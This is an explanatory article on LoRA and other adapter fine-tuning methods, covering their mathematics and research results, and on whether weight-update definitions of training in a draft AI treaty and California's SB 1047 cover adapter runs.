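# Adapter and LoRA fine-tuning under a weight-update definition of AI training

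## What weights are, and why rules define training by changes to them

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, and training sets them. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model (the base model), usually on a small set of examples and for a narrow purpose such as answering medical questions. Full fine-tuning can change all of the base model's weights. Adapter methods, which are cheaper, freeze those weights, attach a small set of new numbers and train only the new numbers. The best known adapter method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

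Governments have begun to regulate AI training, and some researchers have drafted treaties that would forbid the largest training runs. Such rules need a definition of training, and a natural one is a change to a model's weights. They also need a measure of a training run's size, and most use the number of arithmetic operations. Both are hard to apply to adapter fine-tuning, for reasons that are easiest to see in a single training step.

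### One layer, one update

A neural network passes data through layers of simple units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a weight as the strength of the connection between two such units. A layer takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and sends the sums on to the layer above. (Most layers also apply a simple non-linear function, which the example here leaves out.)

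If a layer with two inputs and one output has weights of 0.5 and 0.2, then inputs of 1 and 2 produce an output of 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9. This calculation, from input to output, is the forward pass.

Now suppose the right answer was 2. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. Half the squared error is a common choice, and here it gives ½ × (0.9 − 2)² = 0.605. Language models use a different loss, which grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the word that came next.

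The backward pass computes the gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. In this layer, each gradient equals the error times the weight's input, so it is −1.1 for the first weight and −2.2 for the second. The minus signs mean that raising either weight slightly would lower the loss.

The optimizer then changes the weights. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, subtracts from each weight its gradient multiplied by a small constant, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.61 and 0.42. The same inputs now produce 0.61 + 0.84 = 1.45, and the loss falls to about 0.15. A long training run repeats this training step many times on fresh examples.

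Large networks do the same arithmetic with matrices. If $W$ is a layer's weight matrix and $x$ its input, the forward pass computes $y = Wx$. The backward pass arrives from the layer above with a vector $\delta$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, and computes two things from it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{\top}\delta$$

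The left-hand product holds the gradients for this layer's weights. The right-hand product is the error signal for the layer below. Computing the error signal requires $W$ but doesn't require changing it, so gradients can flow backward through a matrix that the optimizer never updates. Adapter methods depend on this.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Pretraining builds the model's general abilities. It usually starts from random weights and runs through billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

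Post-training is any training after pretraining. It includes supervised fine-tuning, on examples of the desired output, and reinforcement learning, in which a score for each output determines the direction of the update. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This stage needs far less computation than pretraining and can need very little data. The same report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they had generated with stronger models.

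Inference is the use of a model after training, and it consists only of forward passes. A user may type in ten pages of instructions and get very different behaviour from the model, but its weights stay the same. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for customers to audit the fine-tuning and inference that a company performs for them on its own machines. For inference, its protocol records only forward passes, because there are no parameter updates to check.

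### Why regulators count operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A forward pass through a large layer takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four, because it computes two matrix products where the forward pass computes one. Together they give a common rule of thumb for language models of six operations per weight for every token, which is a word or part of a word. By this rule, training a model of 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would need roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

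The total is a count of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations if it runs at that speed for a week. The developer can calculate the total from the planned size of the model and the data, and an outsider who knows how many chips ran and for how long can calculate an upper limit.

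A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run or a model falls under a rule. It is a substitute for measuring capabilities, which regulators would prefer to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that limiting capabilities directly would be better, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, and by then it might be too late. A developer can, however, estimate FLOP before the run begins.

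The substitute works as well as it does because of scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between the computation used in pretraining and the model's loss. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can check the amount of computation without learning the developer's secrets, and that a high threshold spares small developers because computation costs money. They still call computation a crude proxy and want it used as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, with the developer's obligations then decided on other evidence.

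The number of training operations (FLOP) is a crude measure of capability, because better algorithms and better data produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and believes that the recent trend is faster. It also warns that the link between FLOP and capability is reasonably well studied only for pretraining. The effect of post-training operations on performance is much less certain, and nearly all adapter training is post-training.

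### The weight-update definition

A limit on AI training needs a clear definition of training. A weight-update definition counts a computation as training if it changes a model's weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft treaty that uses a version of this definition, based on the optimization of an AI's parameters.

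The main advantage of defining training by weight changes is that they are physical events. The weights are numbers in a computer's memory, and anyone with copies from before and after can compare them. Training can also be detected in the hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that chips sharing a training run have to exchange gradients, which take up far more bandwidth than the text going in and out of a model in use. They suggest grouping chips, say 128 at a time, with fast links inside the group and an outside connection that has enough bandwidth for text but too little for gradients. This would hinder only runs too large for one group, which is a serious limit for fine-tuning, but it does show that the distinction between training and inference is physical as well as definitional.

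The definition also excludes ordinary use from the rule. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and few governments would want to regulate each of their questions. This matters a great deal for the draft treaty, because Scher and colleagues want to stop AI capabilities from advancing while people keep using existing models. They write that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

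The developer's purpose does not affect whether an update counts as training. A hospital adapting a model to its patient records and a group adapting one to weapons design perform the same kind of update, so an inspector can decide that training took place without determining why. This makes the definition easy to apply but also very broad, which is one reason to pair it with a threshold that exempts small runs.

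Defining training by weight changes has a known drawback. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that the main existing compute thresholds ignore inference, although developers now get considerable gains by letting a model reason for longer, sampling many answers or connecting it to software tools. None of these methods changes the weights. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability which would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes up the difference at inference. This gap in coverage is at least a foreseeable result of drawing the boundary between training and use. Adapters are a stranger case, because any engineer would say they involve training.

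### The same update with the weights frozen

The earlier layer with weights 0.5 and 0.2 can also be trained with those weights frozen. Two new numbers, both starting at zero, multiply the same inputs and add their products to the output. The first forward pass still gives an output of 0.9 and a loss of 0.605. The backward pass gives the new numbers gradients of −1.1 and −2.2, and the optimizer moves them to 0.11 and 0.22. The output is now 0.9 + 0.11 + 0.44 = 1.45, the same as after ordinary training. But the original weights are still 0.5 and 0.2, so a comparison of the base model before and after would find no difference.

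The example overstates what adapters can do, because its added set of weights is as large as the original. Practical adapters are far smaller (LoRA builds its addition from the product of two thin matrices), so they can't reproduce every change that full fine-tuning could make. Training them by gradient descent on a loss still changes the model's behaviour.

Afterwards, the trainer can keep the new numbers in a separate file and load them alongside the base model whenever someone wants the changed behaviour. Or the trainer can merge them by adding them to the base weights, which leaves one ordinary set, in this case 0.61 and 0.42. Merging changes the base weights, but it is only addition and uses no data, loss or gradients. The weight-update definition rests on the assumption that learning happens together with changes to the original weights. An adapter run can separate the two, because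 the original weights stay fixed during the learning and change only if the trainer merges the adapter later, a step that involves no learning.

One question for anyone who writes or enforces such a rule is whether an adapter run counts as training. The optimizer changes the adapter's numbers, which are themselves parameters, so a rule about optimizing parameters may well cover the run, but a rule about modifying an existing model's weights may not. Much depends on whether the drafters meant to include the adapter's weights or only the existing model's, and they may not have considered the difference.

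If the run does count, the rule must also specify how much computation to count. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the computation of pretraining, and up to about 14% in the largest case they know of, apart from one small robotics model. They would leave it out of the measurement, partly because it is so small and partly because other developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. With adapters, the frozen weights still take part in the forward and backward passes, so training a thousandth of the weights takes much more than a thousandth of the operations needed to train them all. A regulator also has to decide whether to add the computation used to train the base model, since a short run could look negligible without it and enormous with it.

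The FLOP used to train an adapter on a strong base model are a poor guide to what the finished model can do, because most of its capability was there before the run began. In pretraining, by contrast, the operations a regulator counts are the ones that produced the capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, though that figure covers other techniques besides fine-tuning. A fine-tuning run can also be dangerous without adding capability, if it removes the model's trained refusal to help with harmful requests.

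## How adapters and LoRA work

Adapters began as a way to save storage. A company that wanted to use a language model for nine tasks would normally fine-tune and store nine full copies. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) proposed keeping a single frozen copy and adding a few small trainable layers for each task. They had in mind cloud services, where customers keep bringing new tasks.

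### Small layers inside a frozen network

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both consist mainly of weight matrices. Between the parts, the model represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers.

Houlsby and colleagues inserted an adapter after each part. It multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix that reduces it to $m$ numbers, applies a non-linear function $f$, expands the result to $d$ numbers again and adds it to the original vector:

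$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\, f(W_{\text{down}}\, h)$$

This design is called a bottleneck adapter because its middle is narrow, with $m$ much smaller than $d$. Counting the constants added at each of the two steps, it has $2md + d + m$ parameters, or 132,160 when $d$ is 1,024 and $m$ is 64. The new weights start close to zero, so at first $h'$ is almost equal to $h$ and the network behaves much as it did before. Training could fail when the adapter started too far from this state.

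The test model was BERT, a Google language model with 330 million weights. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, full fine-tuning averaged 80.4 and adapters averaged 80.0. The adapters for each task added new weights equal to 3.6% of the model. Nine fully fine-tuned copies take up nine times the storage of the original model, compared with 1.3 times for the frozen model and nine sets of adapters.

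Adapters slow the model down because each added layer has to wait for the layer before it, and chips are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that two versions of the adapter design made a single short request take 21% to 30% longer on a mid-sized GPT-2 model. The delay was only 2% or 3% when 32 longer requests were processed together, but a chatbot often has to answer one person quickly.

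### The LoRA formula

Hu and colleagues removed the delay by placing the new numbers beside an existing weight matrix instead of after it. If $W$ is the frozen matrix and $x$ its input, the layer computes $Wx + \Delta W x$, where $\Delta W$ is the change to be learned. A full-sized $\Delta W$ would have as many numbers as $W$ and save little. LoRA therefore builds it as the product of a tall thin matrix $B$ and a short wide matrix $A$:

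$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. Dividing by $r$ means the trainer doesn't have to search for a new learning rate every time the rank changes.

The rank $r$ limits the changes that LoRA can make to a weight matrix. For example, when $r = 1$, $B$ could be the column (1, 2, 3) and $A$ the row (4, 5, 6). Their product is a 3 by 3 matrix with rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18). Every row is a multiple of the first, and no choice of the six numbers in $B$ and $A$ could produce nine unrelated entries. A higher rank adds together more matrices of this kind, which allows a more complicated change.

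The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with about 7 billion weights, has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. At rank 1 it has 8,192. At rank 2,048 it has as many numbers as the matrix itself, so there is no saving.

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the model's behaviour is unchanged. The gradients show why only one of the two can start at zero. With $\delta$ again standing for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, they are:

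$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\delta (Ax)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}\delta x^{\top}$$

On the first step, $B$ is zero, so the gradient for $A$ is zero and only $B$ changes. After that, both change. If $A$ also started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and the adapter would never learn. Neither formula requires the gradient for $W$, the large matrix $\delta x^{\top}$ that full fine-tuning has to compute.

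### What freezing the weights saves

LoRA mainly saves memory. Training a weight with Adam, the optimizer that Hu and colleagues used, requires storing the weight's gradient and two running averages. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory for full fine-tuning of a model with 65 billion weights at more than 780 GB, or about 12 bytes per weight. The weight itself takes up two of those bytes. The other ten hold its gradient and running averages, which LoRA stores only for the adapter's parameters.

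For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB, roughly what the frozen weights alone occupy. With rank 4 and adapters on only two matrices per block, the saved file shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would then need 354 GB of storage rather than 35 terabytes. LoRA saves much less arithmetic, since a run still needs about two-thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning.

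QLoRA, the method of Dettmers and colleagues, also compresses the frozen weights. It rounds each weight to one of 16 values, so each takes four bits of storage instead of 16. The 16 values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie, and each block of 64 weights has its own scale. When a layer runs, the software converts its rounded weight matrix back to 16-bit numbers for the multiplication. Gradients pass through this approximate matrix to the adapter, which stays in 16-bit form.

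This cut the memory needed for the 65-billion-weight model from more than 780 GB to under 48 GB, enough to fit on one professional graphics chip. Dettmers and colleagues trained a chatbot on such a chip in 24 hours. With GPT-4 as the judge, it scored 99.3% of ChatGPT's level on one set of questions. They warned that chatbot benchmarks of that kind weren't trustworthy, so the memory figures are the more reliable result.

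The QLoRA paper also found that making the adapter smaller saves almost no memory. In a 7-billion-weight model, the rounded base took up 5,048 MB and a typical adapter 26 MB. Adapters were therefore small enough to put on every layer, which was necessary because the usual placement on two attention matrices per block couldn't match full fine-tuning.

### Merging, and serving many adapters at once

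A LoRA adapter can be merged into the base weights because $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The merged model has the same number of weights as the original and runs at the same speed. Hu and colleagues stressed this advantage over bottleneck adapters, which contain a non-linear function and so can't be merged into a neighbouring matrix.

Merging is also reversible. Anyone who has the adapter can subtract its product to recover the original weights, apart from small rounding errors, and then add another adapter's product. Merging can happen during training too. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning with software that couldn't run their unusual adapters, so at every step they merged the adapter into a working copy of the weights, generated answers with that copy, and then used the unmerged form to compute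 the update.

Merging is usually the wrong choice for a company with many customers, because each merged model is another full copy. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the adapters separate. Requests for different adapters all need the same multiplication by $W$, so the system does it for the whole batch together, then computes each request's own small addition and adds it to the result. It stores the adapters in the computer's ordinary memory and copies to the chip only those that the current batch needs. The system could serve thousands of adapters from one chip, with up to four times the throughput of the standard serving software of the time.

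*LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website built on the same principle, which served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, to thousands of users from a single A100 chip. In this kind of setup, the fine-tuned model a customer uses never exists as a complete set of weights. For each request, the system combines the frozen base's contribution with the adapter's only in the layer's output.

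### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The size of the gap left by a training rule that overlooks adapters depends on what adapters can do. If LoRA performed much worse than full fine-tuning, serious developers would still need full fine-tuning, and the rule would cover them. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning, with ranks as low as one or two on some GPT-3 tasks, but those tasks were fairly easy by later standards.

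Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on harder tasks in programming and mathematics. They trained Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, either by continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or by instruction tuning on far smaller sets of questions with answers. They used LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. They tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

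| Training data | Test | Best score, full fine-tuning | Best score, LoRA at rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text, up to 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematics, raw text, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code, questions and answers, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics, questions and answers, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 64.2% | 63.4% |

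On raw text LoRA was clearly behind, and the gap widened with more data. On questions and answers it caught up, though only at a rank well above common practice: for code, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7% after four passes through the data. Biderman and colleagues also examined what full fine-tuning had done to the weights and found changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. This counts against the original idea that fine-tuning needs only a low-rank change, at least for hard subjects. (It doesn't show that the model needed all of that rank.)

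*LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, is more favourable to LoRA. The company wants to make fine-tuning widely accessible, so it has some interest in the answer, but the experiments are broad. Schulman and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 on Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, and OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. They tried a range of learning rates for every condition and measured the loss instead of scoring answers on a benchmark.

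At high rank, LoRA's loss fell along nearly the same curve as full fine-tuning's. At lower ranks, it followed that curve at first and then fell more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. The researchers interpret this as the adapter running out of capacity. Past that point, it keeps learning, but less efficiently.

A rough calculation of adapter capacity connects the two sets of results. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so it could hold perhaps 1.4 billion tokens. The 20 billion tokens of raw text in the experiments by Biderman and colleagues far exceed the capacity of an adapter of about that size, while the question sets fit easily. But by the same calculation,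 a rank-64 adapter could hold about 350 million tokens, and it still did badly on a code set of 73 million. Capacity therefore explains the gap on raw text much better than the gap on that code set.

LoRA's performance also depends on which matrices it adapts. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and many people copied them. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on the feed-forward matrices, which contain most of a model's weights, did far better. Attention-only adapters at rank 256 performed worse than feed-forward adapters at rank 128, although the two had almost the same number of parameters. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and in some experiments large batches hurt it more than they hurt full fine-tuning, whatever the rank. Comparisons that get these settings wrong will understate how well LoRA can perform.

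In reinforcement learning, the two methods performed equally well even at rank 1. In these runs the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, a program marked each answer right or wrong, and the optimizer made the better answers more likely. The model generates each answer itself, so the only new information is the mark, which is at most one bit. The run could therefore teach the model at most about 320,000 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, every token of an example carries information that the model may have to store.

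This argument shows that the adapter has enough room, but not that training will find the right numbers. The experiments show that it does, for mathematics with answers a program can check and for models of about 8 billion weights. Thinking Machines Lab adds that other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more than one bit from each attempt. There is some support from outside mathematics. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work on LLaMA 7B in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning from human preferences. It also cites a project that used LoRA reinforcement learning to substantially improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight model for about $9.

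The experiments suggest that a developer can do most post-training with LoRA and lose little performance, provided the rank is high enough and the adapters cover all layers. LoRA is still weaker than full fine-tuning at teaching a model a large body of new material, where training begins to resemble pretraining. Even so, a rule that did not cover adapters would miss a large share of what post-training can achieve.

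### What the model forgets

A model trained on one subject tends to get worse at others. Biderman and colleagues measured this with tests of common sense and school science. After continued pretraining on code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on these tests and the rank-256 LoRA model averaged 61.7%. After training on mathematics, the two models scored nearly the same. The researchers interpreted these results to mean that LoRA keeps the model closer to its original state.

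*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) disputes that this is an advantage of LoRA. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at the learning rate that was best for learning the new subject, but full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower rate. The paper reports that when the comparison covers a range of rates, some fully fine-tuned version always learns more and forgets less than LoRA. Its experiments reproduce the earlier finding when they use a single rate, which makes this explanation convincing. However, one of the main comparisons uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and full fine-tuning in that comparison uses the same optimizer as pretraining.

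*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the weights the two methods produce. It uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a list of directions, each with a number for its strength. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest directions of the original matrix, while LoRA added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals. The paper calls these intruder dimensions. They appeared even where both methods scored equally well on the new task. In one set of runs they disappeared at rank 2,048, where LoRA can make almost any change to the matrix.

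To test whether these directions cause forgetting, researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening an ordinary direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that these directions cause forgetting, because the researchers changed only one direction in each matrix.

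The effect builds up when several adapters are trained and merged in turn. Shuttleworth and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks. Each merge added more intruder dimensions, and the model lost its earlier skills faster than under full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually causes less forgetting on a single task. They take this as a reason to keep adapters separate. Someone with copies of the weights from before and after a change might also be able to use the intruder dimensions to tell which method produced it, at least when the rank was low.

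### Adapters of a few bytes

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, even a rank-1 adapter may be far larger than necessary. Morris and colleagues tested this with TinyLoRA, which takes the strongest directions of each frozen matrix, usually two, and combines them through fixed random matrices. It trains only the few numbers that weight those random matrices. Many layers can share these numbers, so in the extreme case the whole model has one trainable parameter.

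In their best-known result, training 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, brought Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to 91% on GSM8K. The untrained model's score is 76% in the paper's text but 88.2% in its results table, which takes the figure from other researchers, so the gain could be 15 points or fewer than four. The average over six mathematics tests is more informative. It was 40.3% for the untrained model, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with full fine-tuning of all 7.6 billion.

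Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at this size, reaching only 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from written solutions has to absorb the wording along with the method, because nothing marks which parts matter. When a model learns from rewards, features unrelated to a correct answer average out over many attempts.

Thirteen parameters are too few to store school mathematics, so Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) notes that the 13-parameter result came from models that had already been instruction-tuned. It reports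 that on models fresh from pretraining, reinforcement learning with very sparse adapters fails if their parameters are placed at random and works only if the trainer chooses the places well.

Two other papers from 2026 use somewhat larger adapters. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* trained rank-32 adapters on the original models to imitate versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. With 100 training problems and adapters less than 0.5% of the model's size, the adapted models matched the accuracy of the reinforcement-trained versions on two mathematics tests. *BoostLoRA* trains a series of tiny adapters, each on the problems the model still gets wrong. Twenty rounds at rank 2 can add up to a change of rank 40. The method reached 89.1% on GSM8K with a 3-billion-weight model, compared with 87.0% for full fine-tuning. ReLoRA and GaLore apply a related idea to training whole models.

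All of these results are for mathematics, and Morris and colleagues say theirs may not carry over to other fields. The results still show that the number of trained parameters is a poor measure of how much a training run changes a model's behaviour.

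## Whether training an adapter modifies a model's weights

A company that trains a LoRA adapter on an open-weight model can truthfully report that it changed none of the model's weights. It can then merge the adapter into the model within minutes, which changes the weights but keeps the behaviour the adapter produced. Whether the training run modified the model's weights depends on what counts as the model, and under some legal texts the answer determines whether the run qualifies as fine-tuning.

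### The literal argument

The argument that adapter training doesn't modify the model is that the base model's file never changes, and deleting the adapter's file restores the original model exactly. On this view, an adapter is an accessory, like a prompt or a program that runs alongside the model, so a rule about changing a model's weights doesn't cover it.

The claim that training an adapter leaves the base weights unchanged is nearly always true. A partial exception is the reinforcement learning run with 13 trained parameters. The researchers merged the adapter into a working copy of the model at every step, so the chips held changed weights during the run, although the saved base stayed the same. An inspector examining the chips' memory could have reached a different conclusion from one examining the saved files.

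The claim that the adapter lies outside the model is much weaker. LoRA's two matrices turn one internal vector into another, so they are useless without the layers before and after them. Once the software loads the adapter, every token passes through both the frozen matrices and the added ones. In the literal argument, "the model" means the base alone, but anyone who uses the adapter runs the two together.

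The comparison with prompts also fails, because a person writes a prompt, whereas an optimizer finds the adapter's numbers by lowering a loss on examples, with the same forward and backward passes as other training. Soft prompts are harder to classify. They are a few vectors placed before the user's text, like a written prompt, but gradient descent sets their values. They belong with adapters under a definition based on learning, but with prompts under one based on the original weights.

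### The equivalence argument

The opposing argument is that a rule covering the merged model, whose weights plainly differ from the original, should also cover the base model with its adapter loaded. Both compute the same function, and a simple addition is all that's needed to turn the unmerged model into the merged one.

For LoRA, the claim that they compute the same function is a line of algebra:

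$$\left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$$

The left side is the merged layer and the right side is the frozen layer with the adapter beside it. The two are equal in exact arithmetic, but computers round. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 0.5 is about 0.5039. If an adapter raises a weight from 0.5 to 0.501, merging rounds the result back to 0.5. These errors go up as often as down, so they mostly cancel across thousands of weights, and it is usually fair to call the two layers "the same up to rounding".

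Treating a merged model as equivalent to the base plus its adapter is less fair when the base is a 4-bit copy, as in QLoRA. The rounding is so coarse that merging into the 4-bit form can wipe out much of what the adapter learned. The trainer can avoid this by converting the copy to 16-bit numbers before merging. Merging the adapter into the original, unrounded weights instead produces a slightly different model, because the adapter was trained with the rounded ones. If $W$ is the original matrix and $W_q$ is the rounded one, the two merged versions differ by $W - W_q$. The equivalence therefore holds strictly only for the base that the trainer used.

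Some adapters, including the bottleneck design, can't be merged into the model's weights, and a system that switches adapters between requests can't be replaced by a single merged model. If the case for coverage depended on merging, a developer could avoid the rule by choosing one of these designs. The better reason to cover all adapters is that their values were set by training and the model's output depends on them. This is easy to see with LoRA because it can be merged, but other adapters change the model's behaviour just as much without merging.

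Merging an adapter into the model's weights is trivial, and anyone who has both the model and adapter files can do it. For a rank-16 adapter on every matrix, merging takes about 33 operations per weight. Training the adapter takes about four operations per weight for each token, so merging takes roughly as much arithmetic as training on eight tokens.

Whether a rule may depend on a trivial step is a policy question. Many rules do, including one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which requires states to keep every cluster of chips above a certain capacity in a monitored facility. Connecting two smaller groups of chips with a fast cable can create such a cluster. The drafters accept this and also ban splitting up clusters to stay below the limit. But connecting the cable gives the owner the new ability to train across both groups of chips, whereas merging an adapter into a model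 adds no ability that the two didn't already have when used together unmerged.

A rule that depended on merging would also assign responsibility oddly. A hobbyist who downloaded an adapter and merged it would count as modifying the weights, while the company that spent weeks training the adapter would not. If the rule required learning and a change to existing weights in the same process, neither would count as having trained anything.

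On balance, the equivalence argument is the better one, at least as a guide to what a rule ought to cover, though what existing texts cover depends on their wording. One objection is that the argument would also make prompting equivalent to a weight change, since a developer can train a model to behave as though it had always read a certain long prompt. But turning a prompt into weights takes a new training run, whereas an adapter's training is already over when somebody merges it.

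### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search or learning methods, and they list fine-tuning as an example. They describe parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", which fits both LoRA's matrices and the base model's frozen ones. The treaty defines an AI as a computational system that performs tasks. After an adapter run, that system consists of the base model and the adapter, so the adapter's weights are among its parameters.

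Another definition in the same article, concerning "methods used to create frontier models", supports the opposite reading. It includes post-training but excludes methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Adapter training is a form of post-training that leaves the trained model's parameters unchanged, so the definition, read literally, both includes and excludes it.

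The example of prompting suggests that the drafters meant to exclude only methods that involve no training. The limits on training runs don't use this phrase, so the contradiction doesn't affect them. It could still affect the treaty's separate restrictions on research, because a laboratory might claim that work on better adapters fell outside them. Excluding only methods that "do not optimize any parameters" would resolve the contradiction.

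The commentary on the training limits also supports including adapters. Scher and colleagues accept that states can't stop people from using open-weight models released before the treaty, but think states can prevent large modifications through post-training. A large adapter-training run on a downloaded model is such a modification.

An evader shouldn't be able to use the treaty's pretraining limit, which is ten times higher, by claiming that the adapter is a new AI whose parameters the run is optimizing for the first time. Under the treaty, any training on an existing AI counts as post-training. An adapter also performs no tasks by itself, so it's hard to call it an AI.

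### California and New York

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed, gives the literal argument more support. It defined fine-tuning as "adjusting the model weights" of a covered model (a very large and expensive one), or of a derivative, "by exposing it to additional data". In an adapter run, the covered model processes additional data, but its own weights don't change. However, the bill defined a model weight more broadly, as any number in an AI model that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs. The adapter's numbers fit that definition if the model is the base and adapter together, so the text supports both readings.

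The bill had four categories of derivative:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned, within stated limits on computation and cost
- a copy combined with other software.

As worded, the category for fine-tuned copies included only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe the category in the same way. A copy with $1,000 of full fine-tuning therefore seems to fit none of the first three categories. A copy with a $1,000 adapter in a separate file might still count as one combined with other software. (So might the fully fine-tuned copy, if "other software" includes the program that runs it, but then the category would take in every model in use.)

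A company might use the literal argument to deny that its adapter run was fine-tuning, hoping to keep the result outside the bill, and instead bring it in as a software combination. The consequences would have fallen mainly on the original developer, who had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't cause mass casualties or comparable harm. For very expensive runs, however, the argument would have worked as intended. Fine-tuning above the limits on both computation and cost made the trainer a developer with duties of its own, and to avoid those duties a company could have argued that its adapter run wasn't fine-tuning.

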